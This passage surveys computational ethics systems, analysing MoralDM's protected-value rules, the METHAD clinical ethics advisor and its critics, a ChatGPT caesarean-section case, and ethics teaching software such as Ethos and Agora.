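The test cases also used the same small vocabulary as the training cases, so they could not show how the network would handle an unfamiliar consideration. Much larger classifiers have a related weakness. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reports that classifiers trained on the *Moral Stories* dataset performed substantially worse on contrast sets, which are test examples with small, deliberate changes.

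In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) is more pessimistic than Dancy about learning from examples. Graff argues that people learn the right lessons from moral examples because they share a form of life, so machines are unlikely to become fully competent. Graff still thinks such machines may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where moral sensitivity matters less.

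Guarini's network gave verdicts without reasons, so it could not have advised anyone. Guarini (2013) accepts this in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, but suggests that another process could use the similarities the network detects to reason from cases.

### MoralDM and the food convoy

MoralDM combined written rules with analogies to earlier cases. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, designed it to reproduce the answers people give in psychology experiments. In their main example, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second, larger camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to divert it.

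Psychologists explain such answers by what they call sacred or protected values, which people refuse to trade against other things. When an action would violate such a value, people pay less attention to the numbers and prefer to do nothing.

MoralDM took the dilemmas as text, but someone first had to rewrite them in simplified English. A language program, with some human help, then translated them into logic using a store of 1.2 million facts about everyday life. Dehghani and colleagues wanted to avoid hand-coding partly because a builder who codes each story can, even unintentionally, describe it in whatever way makes the program succeed. Rewriting the stories in simplified English reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The original story says that 100 people "will die as a result", while the simplified one says that the order "will cause 100 people to die", which makes explicit the causal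 link the program needs.

Fixed rules then checked for a protected value, and another module compared the outcomes. Two quantities counted as close if the difference between them was no more than *k* times the larger one. The program chose *k* separately for each dilemma and raised it if a protected value was at stake, so that quantities were more likely to count as close. The decision rules were:

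- With no protected value, choose the option with the better total outcome.
- With a protected value and outcomes that are close, choose the option that does not violate the value.
- With a protected value and outcomes that are far apart, choose the better total.

In the convoy case, causing deaths violated a protected value and the program treated the outcomes as close, so it left the convoy alone.

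The published formulas don't quite produce this result. Dehghani and colleagues give diverting the convoy a utility of 900 (1,000 saved minus 100 killed) and doing nothing a utility of −900. These differ by 1,800, so *k* would have to be at least 2 for them to count as close, but its maximum is supposed to be 1. The formulas do work if the quantities compared are 1,000 lives and 100 lives. The program starts with *k* = 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9, which is exactly the relative gap between the two numbers. A protected value raises *k* to about 1.01, so the numbers count as close. Without one, *k* falls to about 0.79, and they count as far apart.

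But *k* starts exactly at the gap between the outcomes whatever the numbers are, so on this reading their size makes no difference. Even with a million lives on one side and one on the other, a protected value would make the outcomes count as close, unless the program also adjusted *k* for the causal structure of the story. The psychological finding was only that people become less sensitive to numbers, not that they ignore them.

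### Reasoning from solved dilemmas

While the rules ran, a second module looked for analogies. It used the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that people draw analogies by matching relations more than surface details. SIROCCO had also matched the structure of cases, but MoralDM used the match to reach its own decision.

One dilemma MoralDM had already solved concerned a road safety programme that saves 50 lives a year. Moving the money elsewhere could save 200 lives, but the 50 would be lost. Roads have little in common with refugee camps on the surface, but the relations in the two stories match well because in each an action would save a larger group and cause deaths in a smaller one. MoralDM had decided not to move the money, so the engine filled in the corresponding part of the convoy story and inferred that the convoy should stay on course.

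The module compared a new dilemma with every solved one. It kept an analogy if the two dilemmas were similar enough and their outcomes were close in both dilemmas or far apart in both. It then chose the option that most of the remaining analogies supported. If the rules and the analogies disagreed, the program followed the rules. If only one produced an answer, the program used that.

### How well it matched people

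In the first experiment, MoralDM gave the same answer as the participants in all eight dilemmas, which came from two psychology studies. Its rules were right every time, but its analogies failed in three dilemmas, once because the program had no solved cases yet and twice because nothing in its memory was similar enough.

Eight out of eight is unlikely by chance, but a one-line program that always chose the option with the worse total outcome would have got the same score, because the participants had chosen that option in all eight dilemmas. The experiment included no dilemma in which people chose the option with the better total, so it could not show whether MoralDM ignored totals too readily.

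The second experiment used all 12 dilemmas from one of the two studies. The language program could not translate eight of them, so the builders coded those by hand. MoralDM gave the same answer as the participants in 11 dilemmas, eight using rules alone and three using analogies. One of those three concerned Israeli settlements, and MoralDM had no rule that marked the land as a protected value for Israelis. It reached the participants' answer by analogy with other dilemmas, such as one about saving a nature reserve. This is fairly good evidence that cases can fill gaps in a set of rules, though it rests on only three dilemmas.

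Dehghani and colleagues also measured how the number of stored cases affected the analogies. They took the eight dilemmas from the first experiment, formed every possible library of one to seven of them (254 in all), and tested each library on the dilemmas it left out. Larger libraries produced more correct answers and fewer failures to answer. Wrong answers also rose, from 18% to 25% of the total, but this change was not statistically significant. The 25% figure, for the largest libraries, is imprecise because it represents only two wrong answers out of eight. There are eight possible libraries of seven cases, and each leaves one dilemma for testing.

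### Predicting a judgement and defending it

*Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023) traces work in this area to two sources, the empirical science of morality and philosophical ethics. MoralDM belongs to the empirical science, so it succeeds when it gives the answer that people give, even if they are wrong. Dehghani (2009), in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, presents it as an alternative to economic models, which treat people as careful maximisers and predict moral decisions badly.

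An aid official who consulted MoralDM about the convoy would therefore learn that most people would not divert it. If she followed them, 900 more people would die than if she diverted it. A utilitarian would call the participants' reluctance a bias, and someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die might call it wisdom. The official needs to know which of them is right, and she cannot determine that from MoralDM's agreement with participants.

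The program's answer could also change with the culture, because it took a community's protected values as an input. Two officials who entered different values could receive opposite answers, both of them accurate predictions about their own communities. Dehghani later studied how Iranian and American participants used culturally important stories in their moral decisions.

A model like this could still help someone decide. It could warn the official that people in the first camp will regard the diversion as unforgivable, whatever the numbers, so she can prepare an explanation. It could also prompt her to ask whether her reluctance comes from a reason she would defend or only from a preference for doing nothing. Dehghani and colleagues did not propose either use. They distinguish MoralDM from Truth-Teller and SIROCCO because MoralDM uses earlier cases for its own reasoning and does not give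 advice.

The code alone doesn't show whether a system is descriptive or normative. MedEthEx also learned to reproduce human verdicts, and its builders could have trained the same program on a survey of hospital visitors instead. It counted as an ethical advisor because they claimed that the verdicts were correct, and that claim needs a defence from outside the program.

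## How did a later system advise on clinical ethics cases?

A group of ethicists and engineers at the Technical University of Munich built a prototype called METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) knew of only one earlier attempt at an algorithmic advisor for clinical ethics, MedEthEx, which could deal only with a competent patient's refusal of treatment. METHAD covered much more of what hospital ethics committees discuss, including the treatment of children, pregnancy and abortion, advance directives and the withdrawal of treatment.

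METHAD gave its advice on a proposed treatment as a number from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Like MedEthEx, it used all four principles of principlism except justice.

### Twenty questions about a patient

A doctor or nurse entered twenty values for each case, alone or together with the patient. The first questions concerned the patient's present health and what would probably happen without the treatment, because an extra month of life may mean little to one patient and a great deal to another. The remaining questions followed the principles:

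- **Beneficence.** How much might the treatment lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, and how likely is each improvement? A slider recorded whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one, since a treatment such as dialysis can extend life while making it less pleasant.
- **Nonmaleficence.** How much might the treatment shorten the patient's life or make it worse, how likely is that, and how much risk will the patient accept?
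- **Autonomy.** Is the patient of age, and how capable is she of deciding? If her capacity is impaired, how closely does her advance directive fit the situation, and how well does her surrogate know her wishes?

Clinicians usually judge that a patient either has capacity or lacks it, but METHAD offered two levels in between, "marginally" and "moderately" capable, as an experiment. If nobody knew what the patient would want, the program was supposed to rely on the benefits and harms alone.

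Quality of life was the hardest value to enter. Meier and colleagues note that outsiders often underestimate how good life is for people with disabilities. Their system let the staff choose a standard questionnaire suited to the illness and enter its total score. This is sensible, though two doctors who chose different questionnaires could enter different values for the same patient.

### From answers to a number

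METHAD used a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a network of causes and effects that a computer can run. Each node stands for a principle or a factor in the case, such as the patient's capacity. Each arrow has a weight, which is positive if an increase in the first node raises the second and negative if it lowers it. METHAD's map had 21 nodes and 54 arrows.

At each step, a node takes the values of all the nodes that point to it, multiplies each by the weight of its arrow and adds up the results. An S-shaped curve then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle, and the output node's final value is the recommendation.

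A map with four nodes is enough to show how this works. The numbers here are purely illustrative and do not come from METHAD. A patient will probably die without a treatment, but she refuses it with full capacity. The nodes "benefit" and "refusal" are facts about the case, so they stay at 1. The other two nodes, "autonomy" and "recommendation", start at 0. There are three arrows:

- benefit to recommendation, +0.6
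- refusal to autonomy, +0.8
- autonomy to recommendation, −1

With the curve f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5x)), the values develop like this:

| Step | Autonomy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | f(0.8) = 0.98 | f(0.6 − 0) = 0.95 |
| 2 | f(0.8) = 0.98 | f(0.6 − 0.98) = 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The map settles at 0.13, which is fairly strong advice against treating her. The recommendation initially jumps to 0.95 because the benefit reaches it directly, while the refusal passes through the autonomy node first. Meier and colleagues show a similar spike in METHAD's output for a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment.

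### Fitting the weights

The ethicists on the team advised on which nodes to include and which to connect. A genetic algorithm then set the weights. It started with a pool of random sets of weights and ran the training cases through each set. It kept the sets whose outputs came closest to the right answers, combined them into new ones and occasionally changed a weight at random. It stopped when the results were good enough or no longer improved.

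The small map also shows what can go wrong. Suppose the algorithm is comparing two guesses that differ only in the weight of the arrow from autonomy to the recommendation. It has two kinds of training case. One is the competent refusal, for which the right answer is 0. The other is an unconscious patient who would benefit just as much and has refused nothing, for which the right answer is 1. (The curve converts a sum of 0 to 0.5, so her autonomy node settles at 0.5.)

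| Weight of autonomy | Competent refusal (right answer 0) | Unconscious patient (right answer 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| −0.6 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

With one case of each kind, the first guess has a total error of about 0.5 and the second about 0.7, so the algorithm picks the first. With three unconscious patients for every refusal, the totals are about 1.3 and 1.1, so it picks the second. With the second guess's weights, the system narrowly recommends treating a competent patient against her will. A search over all the weights could find a better compromise than either guess, but the rarer kind of case would still have less influence on the result.

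When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do with blood transfusions, METHAD's support for treating them was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than it should have been. In most of the training cases, a large benefit and a small risk had coincided with a recommendation to treat. Meier and colleagues corrected this by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. They could do so because they already knew the right answer, which people who consult such a system often do not.

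### Sixty-nine cases

To train METHAD, the team needed cases with answers. They rejected court judgments because the law and ethics sometimes diverge, and public surveys because these can't convey the detail of a clinical case. They preferred cases that had gone before ethics committees, and took them from seven published collections so that METHAD would not learn the habits of their own hospital. Carson Strong, whose casuistic procedure had partly inspired Truth-Teller, co-wrote one of the collections.

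The published source of a case often suggested a solution, which the team used as the correct answer when training METHAD. When it didn't, the team's own ethicists predicted what a committee would decide, and METHAD learned from that prediction instead.

The team trained METHAD on two thirds of the 69 cases and tested it on the remaining third, and did this three times with different divisions. Because a genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten maps for each division and averaged the results. An output of 0.5 or more counted as a recommendation to treat.

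METHAD agreed with the right answers in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. Its output differed from them by 0.11 on average in training and 0.23 in testing. The test results varied a good deal by type of case:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in testing | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% | 0.18 |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% | 0.17 |
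| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% | 0.25 |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% | 0.32 |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% | 0.30 |

METHAD scored best on refusals, at 92%, although it had failed on such cases earlier. The added variations evidently worked, but the team chose them after seeing those failures, so the score partly measures that repair. The mental health score is below 50% but rests on only three cases. The failure on futile treatment is more worrying because requests for it are a common reason for disagreement between families and doctors, and the score rests on nine cases, which is still a small sample but a larger one.

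The 75% score is hard to judge. The answers were effectively yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. If two thirds of the cases had the same right answer, a program that always gave that answer would score 67%. The journal article doesn't report how many of the 69 answers favored treatment, or whether the team always kept a case and its variations together when dividing the data. If some were separated, the program was tested on near copies of its training cases, and its accuracy on new cases is lower than 75%.

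In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) calls 75% a good result for a pilot study but says that clinical use would require much closer agreement.

### What the commentators objected to

METHAD attracted a lot of comment for a prototype. The project's website, *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, lists 26 people or groups who have written about it. The systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* analysed 44 publications from the wider debate, only one of which was based on empirical research. Most of the 44 refer to METHAD or to an earlier proposal for predicting patients' preferences.

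Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the questionnaire's values are subjective, so the advice would depend on who entered them. Meier and colleagues had worried more about missing questions. In their example, a questionnaire doesn't ask whether a treatment will make life worse, so the program could recommend an extra year of excruciating pain. They say that only larger clinical trials can show whether twenty questions are enough, and that their map makes it easy to add more. Adding questions would not help when two doctors answer the same question differently, and Meier and colleagues report no test of how often that happens.

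Coin and Dubljević also think METHAD is biased towards treatment, for two reasons. The first is that its output has no neutral point, since exactly 0.5 counts as approval. An output of exactly 0.5 must be very rare, so this rule alone can't cause much bias. The more serious problem is that 0.51 and 0.49 produce opposite recommendations when both should mean "unsure". Meier and colleagues can reply that the user also sees the number, which they say helps to identify borderline cases. The second reason is that METHAD's questions cover outcomes twice, as benefits and as harms, and leave out fairness. But a topic with more questions need not have more influence on the output, because the training sets the weights. The early results on competent refusals are better evidence of a bias towards treatment, and they came from the choice of cases.

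The omission of justice drew a stronger reaction. Meier and colleagues explain that countries disagree about how to distribute health care fairly, so including any theory of justice would have built a particular health policy into the program. METHAD judged only what was right for the individual patient and left questions such as cost to the user. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues reply in *Automating Justice* (2022) that social and economic conditions are tied to the other factors in the decision. Suppose a poor patient has a worse prognosis after surgery because she can't afford the follow-up care. Her doctor accurately enters the worse prognosis, and METHAD becomes less likely to recommend the operation. Injustice has then affected the advice through the questions on beneficence, and the program cannot flag it.

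Another dispute is about what a committee could gain from numerical weights. *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) argues that they have a real advantage, because people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing what produced them. A committee that disagreed with METHAD could look at the weights, decide that beneficence should count for more in this case, and explain why to the patient.

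The weights in METHAD's fuzzy cognitive map are the same for every patient, so changing one to suit this case would change the advice in others. Meier and colleagues trained ten maps on each division of the data, and two maps could agree with the ethicists equally often while giving autonomy different weights. As a further aid to transparency, they offer graphs of how each case's output changes from step to step. In the four-node example, however, the spike in the graph only showed that the benefit had a shorter path to the output than the refusal. They concede that METHAD will always be more opaque than a good discussion among skilled ethicists.

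Demaree-Cotton and colleagues are less hopeful about accuracy. A program that reads scans can outperform radiologists because later tests show which patients had cancer, including those the radiologists missed. No later test shows whether an ethical verdict was right, so a program that learns from committees' verdicts can at best match the committees, although combining the verdicts of many committees might correct individual mistakes. They add that METHAD's training cases were rather obvious, and that what it learned from them may not carry over to hard cases, such as whether a tiny chance of an acceptable life justifies putting a child through three months of painful intensive care. If the cases were as obvious as they say, METHAD's errors on a quarter of the test cases are more damaging.

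Meier and colleagues had partly accepted this limit from the start. Their stated goal was to replicate what committees typically recommend, and they didn't regard those recommendations as objectively correct. Such a system could still be useful when no committee is available, such as at night.

But committees can also talk to the people involved. In one of METHAD's published examples, the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia want to stop chemotherapy because of its side effects. The treatment is very effective, and both METHAD and the ethicists recommended continuing it. A committee that reached the same answer might also find out what the parents had seen at night, whether better drugs for nausea would help and what the child wanted. METHAD could only support or oppose the treatment. Meier and colleagues raise this concern, asking whether medicine could ever give up the bond between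 patient and staff in ethical decisions. They also accept that approaches built on a patient's story sometimes suit a case better than principles, and say METHAD should not be used for such cases.

Meier and colleagues did not intend METHAD to be used unsupervised in the foreseeable future, and they wanted people to be able to override its advice or appeal against it. Rahimzadeh and colleagues doubt that this is enough. People may rely on a program more than they should, and the first piece of evidence they see can anchor their later judgement even if it is weak. A doctor who overrules METHAD may also wonder how she would justify that if the patient died. Meier and colleagues also suggest that METHAD could give informal guidance to patients and relatives in cases too minor for a committee. This use seems especially risky because the fewest experts would be around to notice a mistake.

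### ChatGPT and the caesarean section

With a language model, a user can describe the case instead of filling in the questionnaire. Meier's 2026 article compares METHAD with ChatGPT, mainly through an experiment from 2023. In that experiment, Vasiliki Rahimzadeh, who had criticised METHAD's treatment of justice, and three colleagues gave ChatGPT a case about a woman who is 36 weeks pregnant and in labour. She needs a caesarean section because a complication could endanger her and the baby, but she refuses the operation.

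ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles. Rahimzadeh's group and Meier agree that it handled beneficence and justice well. Meier found serious mistakes in the other two paragraphs. ChatGPT repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her refusal for the sake of her own health would be ethically equivalent to overriding it for the sake of the baby's life. For Meier, the case is a dilemma because the two are different. A competent adult may refuse treatment that only she needs, even if she will die, whereas the danger to the baby might justify intervening.

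METHAD's worst early mistakes, too, were on cases where competent patients refused treatment. Its builders could trace those mistakes to the training cases and add more cases, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could discuss the baby, while METHAD's questions concerned a single patient. That may be one reason for METHAD's weak results on pregnancy and abortion.

ChatGPT supplied arguments but did not recommend an action, while METHAD gave a definite recommendation without any argument. Meier attributes the lack of recommendations from chatbots largely to the restrictions companies place on them. He also warns that a chatbot's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. The weights in METHAD's map do determine its output, even if they are hard to turn into reasons a patient would accept.

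A single answer from a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence about the models available in 2026, and Meier cautions against generalising from one model to its successors. He also helped to build the program he compares with ChatGPT. His criticism of the answer is still useful because he identifies a specific ethical confusion that a percentage of agreement would not show.

Meier considers a numerical comparison difficult because the two programs take different inputs and produce different outputs. Researchers should still be able to give a language model the original text of METHAD's 69 cases, ask for a yes or no, and score it against the same answers. The main obstacle is that the cases come from published textbooks, so the cases and their solutions may be in the model's training data. A fair test would need unpublished cases on which a committee had already recorded its verdict.

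The project page of the IEAI, the Munich institute that funded the work, lists METHAD as finished and mentions no clinical use. Meier's ideal successor to METHAD would combine its numerical verdict with a chatbot's written justification, but in 2026 he still described this as a goal. Until such a system exists, he thinks both kinds of program may help people practise moral reasoning, but real decisions are best left to humans.

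## How did teaching software lead students through an ethical decision?

Practice was the whole purpose of the programs that universities used to teach ethics. They took a student through a decision procedure, which is a list of steps for working on a case, and left nearly all of the reasoning to her. The lists vary, but one for professional ethics usually goes something like this:

1. State the problem.
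2. Gather the facts.
3. List the people the decision will affect.
4. Think of possible actions.
5. Test each action against the profession's code and against ethical theories.
6. Decide.
7. Review the decision.

Two students can follow all seven steps on the list and reach different answers. A student who misdescribes the problem at the start can also do the rest perfectly and still reach a wrong answer.

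Teachers put such lists into software partly because their classes had grown. Harris (2004), in *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*, mentions classes of about 600 students a semester at Texas A&M University. In the Netherlands, ethics was a small voluntary subject for engineers around 1990, but by the early 2000s it was compulsory for large numbers of them in Delft and Eindhoven. According to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Agora* page, students learning ethics need personal feedback and discussion, which are hard to provide in a large class.

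The quality of the students' work was another reason. *Teaching Ethics and Technology with Agora, an Electronic Tool* (van der Burg and van de Poel, 2005) reports that Dutch teachers had noticed students jumping to conclusions and overlooking relevant facts. Students also ignored the ethical theories from the lectures or applied them mechanically, and some thought a moral judgement was just an opinion that nobody could discuss rationally. A sequence of steps helps most with the hasty conclusions and overlooked facts, because a student who has to list the facts before judging is less likely to skip them. It does less to improve how students use the theories, and could make them use the theories even worse.

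### Ethos and the textbook method

Donald Searing of Taknosys Software developed the Ethos System, which came with the second edition of *Engineering Ethics*, a textbook by Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins. McLaren describes it in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*. Students chose from ready-made engineering dilemmas, some with video clips and interviews, then framed the problem, outlined the alternatives and evaluated them. Ethos recorded their decisions at each stage so that they could review them later.

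The concepts and tests in Ethos came from the textbook. Harris's 2004 article sets out the method he taught, and it shows how much work "framing the problem" can involve. He has students sort the disagreements in a case into four kinds:

- **Factual.** Melissa must report the lead in her company's drinking water, and the legal limit is 1.0 part per billion. One test gives 0.85 and another gives 1.23. Which test is more accurate?
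- **Conceptual.** Sally designs petrol tanks that must survive a "moderate impact". None caught fire in crashes at 35 miles per hour, but 20% did at 45. What does the government mean by "moderate"?
- **Application.** Larry is a Quaker, and his firm has moved him from passenger planes to military fighters. Does his commitment to nonviolence cover designing a fighter, or only flying one?
- **Moral.** Harry finds that his company is dumping chemicals into the lake that supplies the town's drinking water. He is told that any other method of disposal would cost so much that the plant would have to close, and the plant employs half the town. Should he report it?

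The sorting is useful because each kind of issue needs a different response. Melissa mainly needs to find out which test to trust, and no ethical theory will tell her. (She could also report both readings, though Harris presents her choice as one or the other.)

For application and moral issues, Harris teaches a formal version of casuistry that he calls line drawing. His example is Denise, an engineer who orders rivets from a company called ACME because they are the best available. The next day ACME offers her a trip to a technical forum in Jamaica. To decide whether the trip is a bribe, the student compares it with one clearly innocent case and one clear bribe, and marks where it falls between them on each feature:

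| Feature | Clearly innocent | Denise's trip | Clear bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gift | $1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Timing | After the decision | The day after | Before the decision |
| Reason | Education | About half education, half pleasure | Pleasure |
| Power to decide | Shared with others | Hers alone | Hers alone |
| Quality of product | Best | Best | Worst |

The student must then decide how much each feature matters. Denise had already placed the order, but that may not settle whether the trip was a bribe. Harris concludes that the trip is certainly not a paradigm bribe for her, but adds that it may work as one on other engineers, who learn that buying from ACME leads to nice trips.

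Even placing the marks takes judgement. Harris puts his mark for the size of the gift a little short of the "bribe" end, although the trip is worth exactly as much as the gift in the clear case of bribery. A program could store these marks, but it would need some independent assessment of the case to correct a student who had misplaced one.

### The Dax Cowart program

Robert Cavalier, Preston Covey and David Andersen built an interactive program around one real patient, Dax Cowart. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas left him blind and very badly burned. He repeatedly asked for his treatment to stop, but his doctors continued it. He survived and became a lawyer, but kept saying that they should have respected his decision.

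According to McLaren's chapter, the student watched interviews with Dax, his mother, his doctor, his lawyer and his nurses, and saw film of his painful burn treatment. From time to time, the program asked whether Dax's request to die should be granted. Depending on the answer, it then presented information and opinions that might make the student reconsider.

This is very different from entering scores from −2 to +2 in MedEthEx. The student has to judge from Dax's own words whether pain is distorting his decision, and the film gives her far more information than those scores do.

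The program responded to the student's verdict but not to her reasons. Suppose two students both say that the doctors should let Dax die. One thinks that a competent man may refuse treatment. The other thinks that life as a blind and disabled man would not be worth living, which is a much more questionable reason. Both would see the same material next, and the second student might never have to defend her assumption. McLaren says that neither this program nor Ethos involved intelligent processing. Their designers had prepared every response in advance.

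### Agora's box of steps

Lecturers from the three Dutch technical universities, in Delft, Eindhoven and Twente, developed Agora, a web-based program, with a grant they won in 2002. They began by studying Ethos and a Dutch program called Socrates 2. In Socrates 2, a student considered the moral criteria relevant to a problem, read what different stakeholders thought about them and said whom she agreed with most. The program then evaluated the options on several criteria.

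Van der Burg and van de Poel had two main objections to these programs. One was that each had a fixed sequence of steps, although different theories call for different facts. A utilitarian needs to know everyone's interests, while on their account of Kantian ethics these interests are morally irrelevant. A student who starts by listing interests has already begun to see the case as a utilitarian would, whatever theory she goes on to use. Their other objection was that the programs asked for the student's own view only at the end, when many students just agree with the theory's conclusion.

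So the team made a stock of all the steps they could think of, and let teachers build exercises from it. A short exercise might only train students to separate facts from values. A long one could combine several theories. Take Harry and the lake as an example. A student whose teacher had included all seven types of step would do the following:

1. **Case description.** She summarises the case, though the teacher usually supplies this part.
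2. **Problem statement.** She makes a first attempt at the problem, perhaps "Should Harry report the dumping?"
3. **Problem analysis.** She lists the people involved, the relevant values and the facts. She may also list interests, mark the values that conflict and choose whose decision to examine. Here it would be Harry's, but it could be the company's.
4. **Options for action.** She thinks of as many options as she can, narrows them to two or three and writes down which one seems right to her.
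5. **Ethical evaluation.** She tests the options with one or more theories.
6. **Reflection.** She compares the results with her first answer. The questions include whether she has changed her mind and which evaluation gave the best result.
7. **Discussion.** She adds arguments for and against a statement to a branching diagram, where other students can comment on them.

At the third step, a student could easily enter two unchecked claims as facts. Harris writes only that the chemicals "may pose a health hazard", and Harry has only been told that the plant would have to close. The student's list would look complete, but every later step would rest on those claims.

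At the fifth step, Agora offered five kinds of evaluation: engineering codes, utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and weighing values by common sense. Most came in several versions. Utilitarianism, for instance, had tests for total benefit, Pareto and maximin, the last inspired by Rawls. In its usual form, a Pareto test checks whether one option is better than another for somebody and worse for nobody. Maximin picks the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off.

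These can lead to different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose the student rates two options for each of two equally large groups, the workers and the town's other residents. The ratings are invented. The workers' ratings already include the risk from the water, since they drink it too.

| | Workers | Other residents | Total | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | +4 | −3 | +1 | −3 |
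| Report the dumping | −2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

Saying nothing does better on the total, but reporting does better under maximin. The Pareto test ranks neither option above the other, because each is worse for one of the groups. A Kantian evaluation would ignore these numbers and might start from the fact that the residents don't know what is in the water they are drinking.

Agora had students write down their first answer before running the tests, which let a teacher notice if a student ran them all and kept only the one that supported that answer. Van der Burg and van de Poel had a different reason for asking early. They expected a student who had already committed herself to see more clearly where a theory disagreed with her, and to care more about who was right. But people who have put a judgement in writing may also defend it more stubbornly. They could easily have tested this by asking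 half a class for their intuitions first and the other half last, but they report no such comparison.

For background reading, students took a lift to "theory chambers" where Aristotle, Mill and Kant introduced their ideas. Each room had a bookcase of original texts and a waste-paper basket containing the main criticisms of the theory.

### Who read the answers?

Agora structured students' work but did not assess what they wrote, so teachers gave feedback in three ways. They could project anonymous answers in a lecture and discuss their strengths and weaknesses. They could comment on each student's answers and score them, but this took so long that the designers expected it only in small groups or for group work. They could also enter a "correct" answer and an explanation in advance, which students saw after they had finished.

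Only the third of these was automatic, and it gave the same text to a student who had missed the point and to one who had thought of something better. Van der Burg and van de Poel accept that for many exercises a teacher can give only minimal requirements for a good answer, and might do better to leave the box empty. The lecturers they consulted prioritized two uses of the program, both involving a teacher. Students would do exercises before a lecture that began with feedback on their answers, or before a tutorial in which they argued about the case.

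PETE, the Professional Ethics Tutoring Environment, took students step by step through the analysis of an engineering case to prepare them for class. Ilya Goldin, Kevin Ashley and Rosa Pinkus developed it at the University of Pittsburgh. Ashley already had experience with programs that compare cases, having worked on HYPO, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO. Yet in 2006 the three were still writing about the prospects for an intelligent ethics tutor that could respond to the substance of a student's analysis.

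At the 2005 machine ethics symposium, McLaren proposed basing an intelligent ethics tutor on one of his two programs. SIROCCO was the natural choice because it could suggest what a student had left out. If a student analysed the BART case entirely in terms of loyalty to the employer, for example, SIROCCO could retrieve the provision on public safety and a decided case about an ignored warning. The tutor could then ask the student why neither applies.

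Teaching would also have made the labour of coding cases for SIROCCO easier to justify, because a teacher can code one case and set it for a hundred students. Assessing the students' own arguments would have remained a problem, since a program of that period could check which provisions a student had picked from a menu far more easily than it could interpret a paragraph about why they mattered. The tutor would also have repeated SIROCCO's mistakes, and a student is less able than an experienced engineer to recognise a poor suggestion. McLaren doesn't appear to have published a working version of the tutor.

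### A coach, and two trials

Russell Robbins, William Wallace and Bill Puka tested a simpler approach. *Supporting ethical problem solving* (2004) describes a web-based aid that summarised and simplified much of moral philosophy. Participants read a dilemma, wrote a solution and revised it as they saw fit. McLaren reports that the pages had links to theories and principles and a simple ethics "coach". People who used this full version identified more ways of dealing with the problem than a comparison group whose web pages had no links or coaching.

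That result is relevant because thinking of options is one of the steps students tend to rush. But a count of alternatives doesn't distinguish foolish ones from clever ones. It also can't show whether people thought of more options because of the philosophy or just because the coach reminded them to keep looking.

Robbins and Wallace then designed a much more ambitious system in *Decision support for ethical problem solving* (2007). Several software agents would support a group discussing a dilemma. McLaren lists the planned roles as adviser, group facilitator, coach for the group's interactions and forecaster. The system would have had to respond to what people said to each other, and it drew on a psychological theory of how intentions lead to behaviour and a model of agents with beliefs and desires. McLaren wrote that Robbins and Wallace had designed the system but not implemented it, and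 thought they might have tried to combine too much. They showed a benefit only for their simpler set of web pages.

In *MedEthEx Online*, Fleetwood, Vaught and colleagues (2000) evaluated a program that taught medical ethics and communication skills, using it in an ordinary course. The program had no connection with the Andersons' MedEthEx. One section of the course, with 84 students, replaced two of its group discussions with computerised learning, while the other section kept them. They compared the two sections' final exam scores, scores on particular topics, conversations with standardized patients (people trained to play a patient), students' self-assessments and their ratings of the course.

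*MedEthEx Online* reports similar overall exam scores for the two sections. The computer section did better in specific areas of the exam, felt somewhat more prepared for clinical work and rated the course slightly higher. The two sections dealt with the standardized patients differently but about equally well. Since only two discussions changed, a large difference would have been surprising. The result suggests that a department short of tutors could replace a couple of discussions with the program without obvious harm. It gives little reason to think that the program taught ethics better than a discussion did, and the study didn't test replacing all of the discussions.

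Van der Burg and van de Poel report no trial of Agora with students. They describe the teachers' complaints that led to the program and say which scenarios lecturers preferred, but they don't say whether students who used it jumped to conclusions less often.

Others also recommended tools before anyone had measured their effect. Michael Loui, who taught engineering ethics at the University of Illinois, published an article in 2005 on four ways to teach ethics with educational technology. Loui (2024) admits in *In the Footsteps of the Pioneers* that he had never tried any of them and had neglected to say so.

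### When the procedure becomes a form

The Agora team worried mainly that a procedure would reduce ethics to following a recipe. Engineering students spend most of their time making things work, and van der Burg and van de Poel found that they tended to treat an ethical theory as another tool, putting the case in, taking the answer out and thinking no further. A screen with a box for each step could easily encourage this, because a student can type "employees, residents, company" under "stakeholders" without considering what any of them stands to lose.

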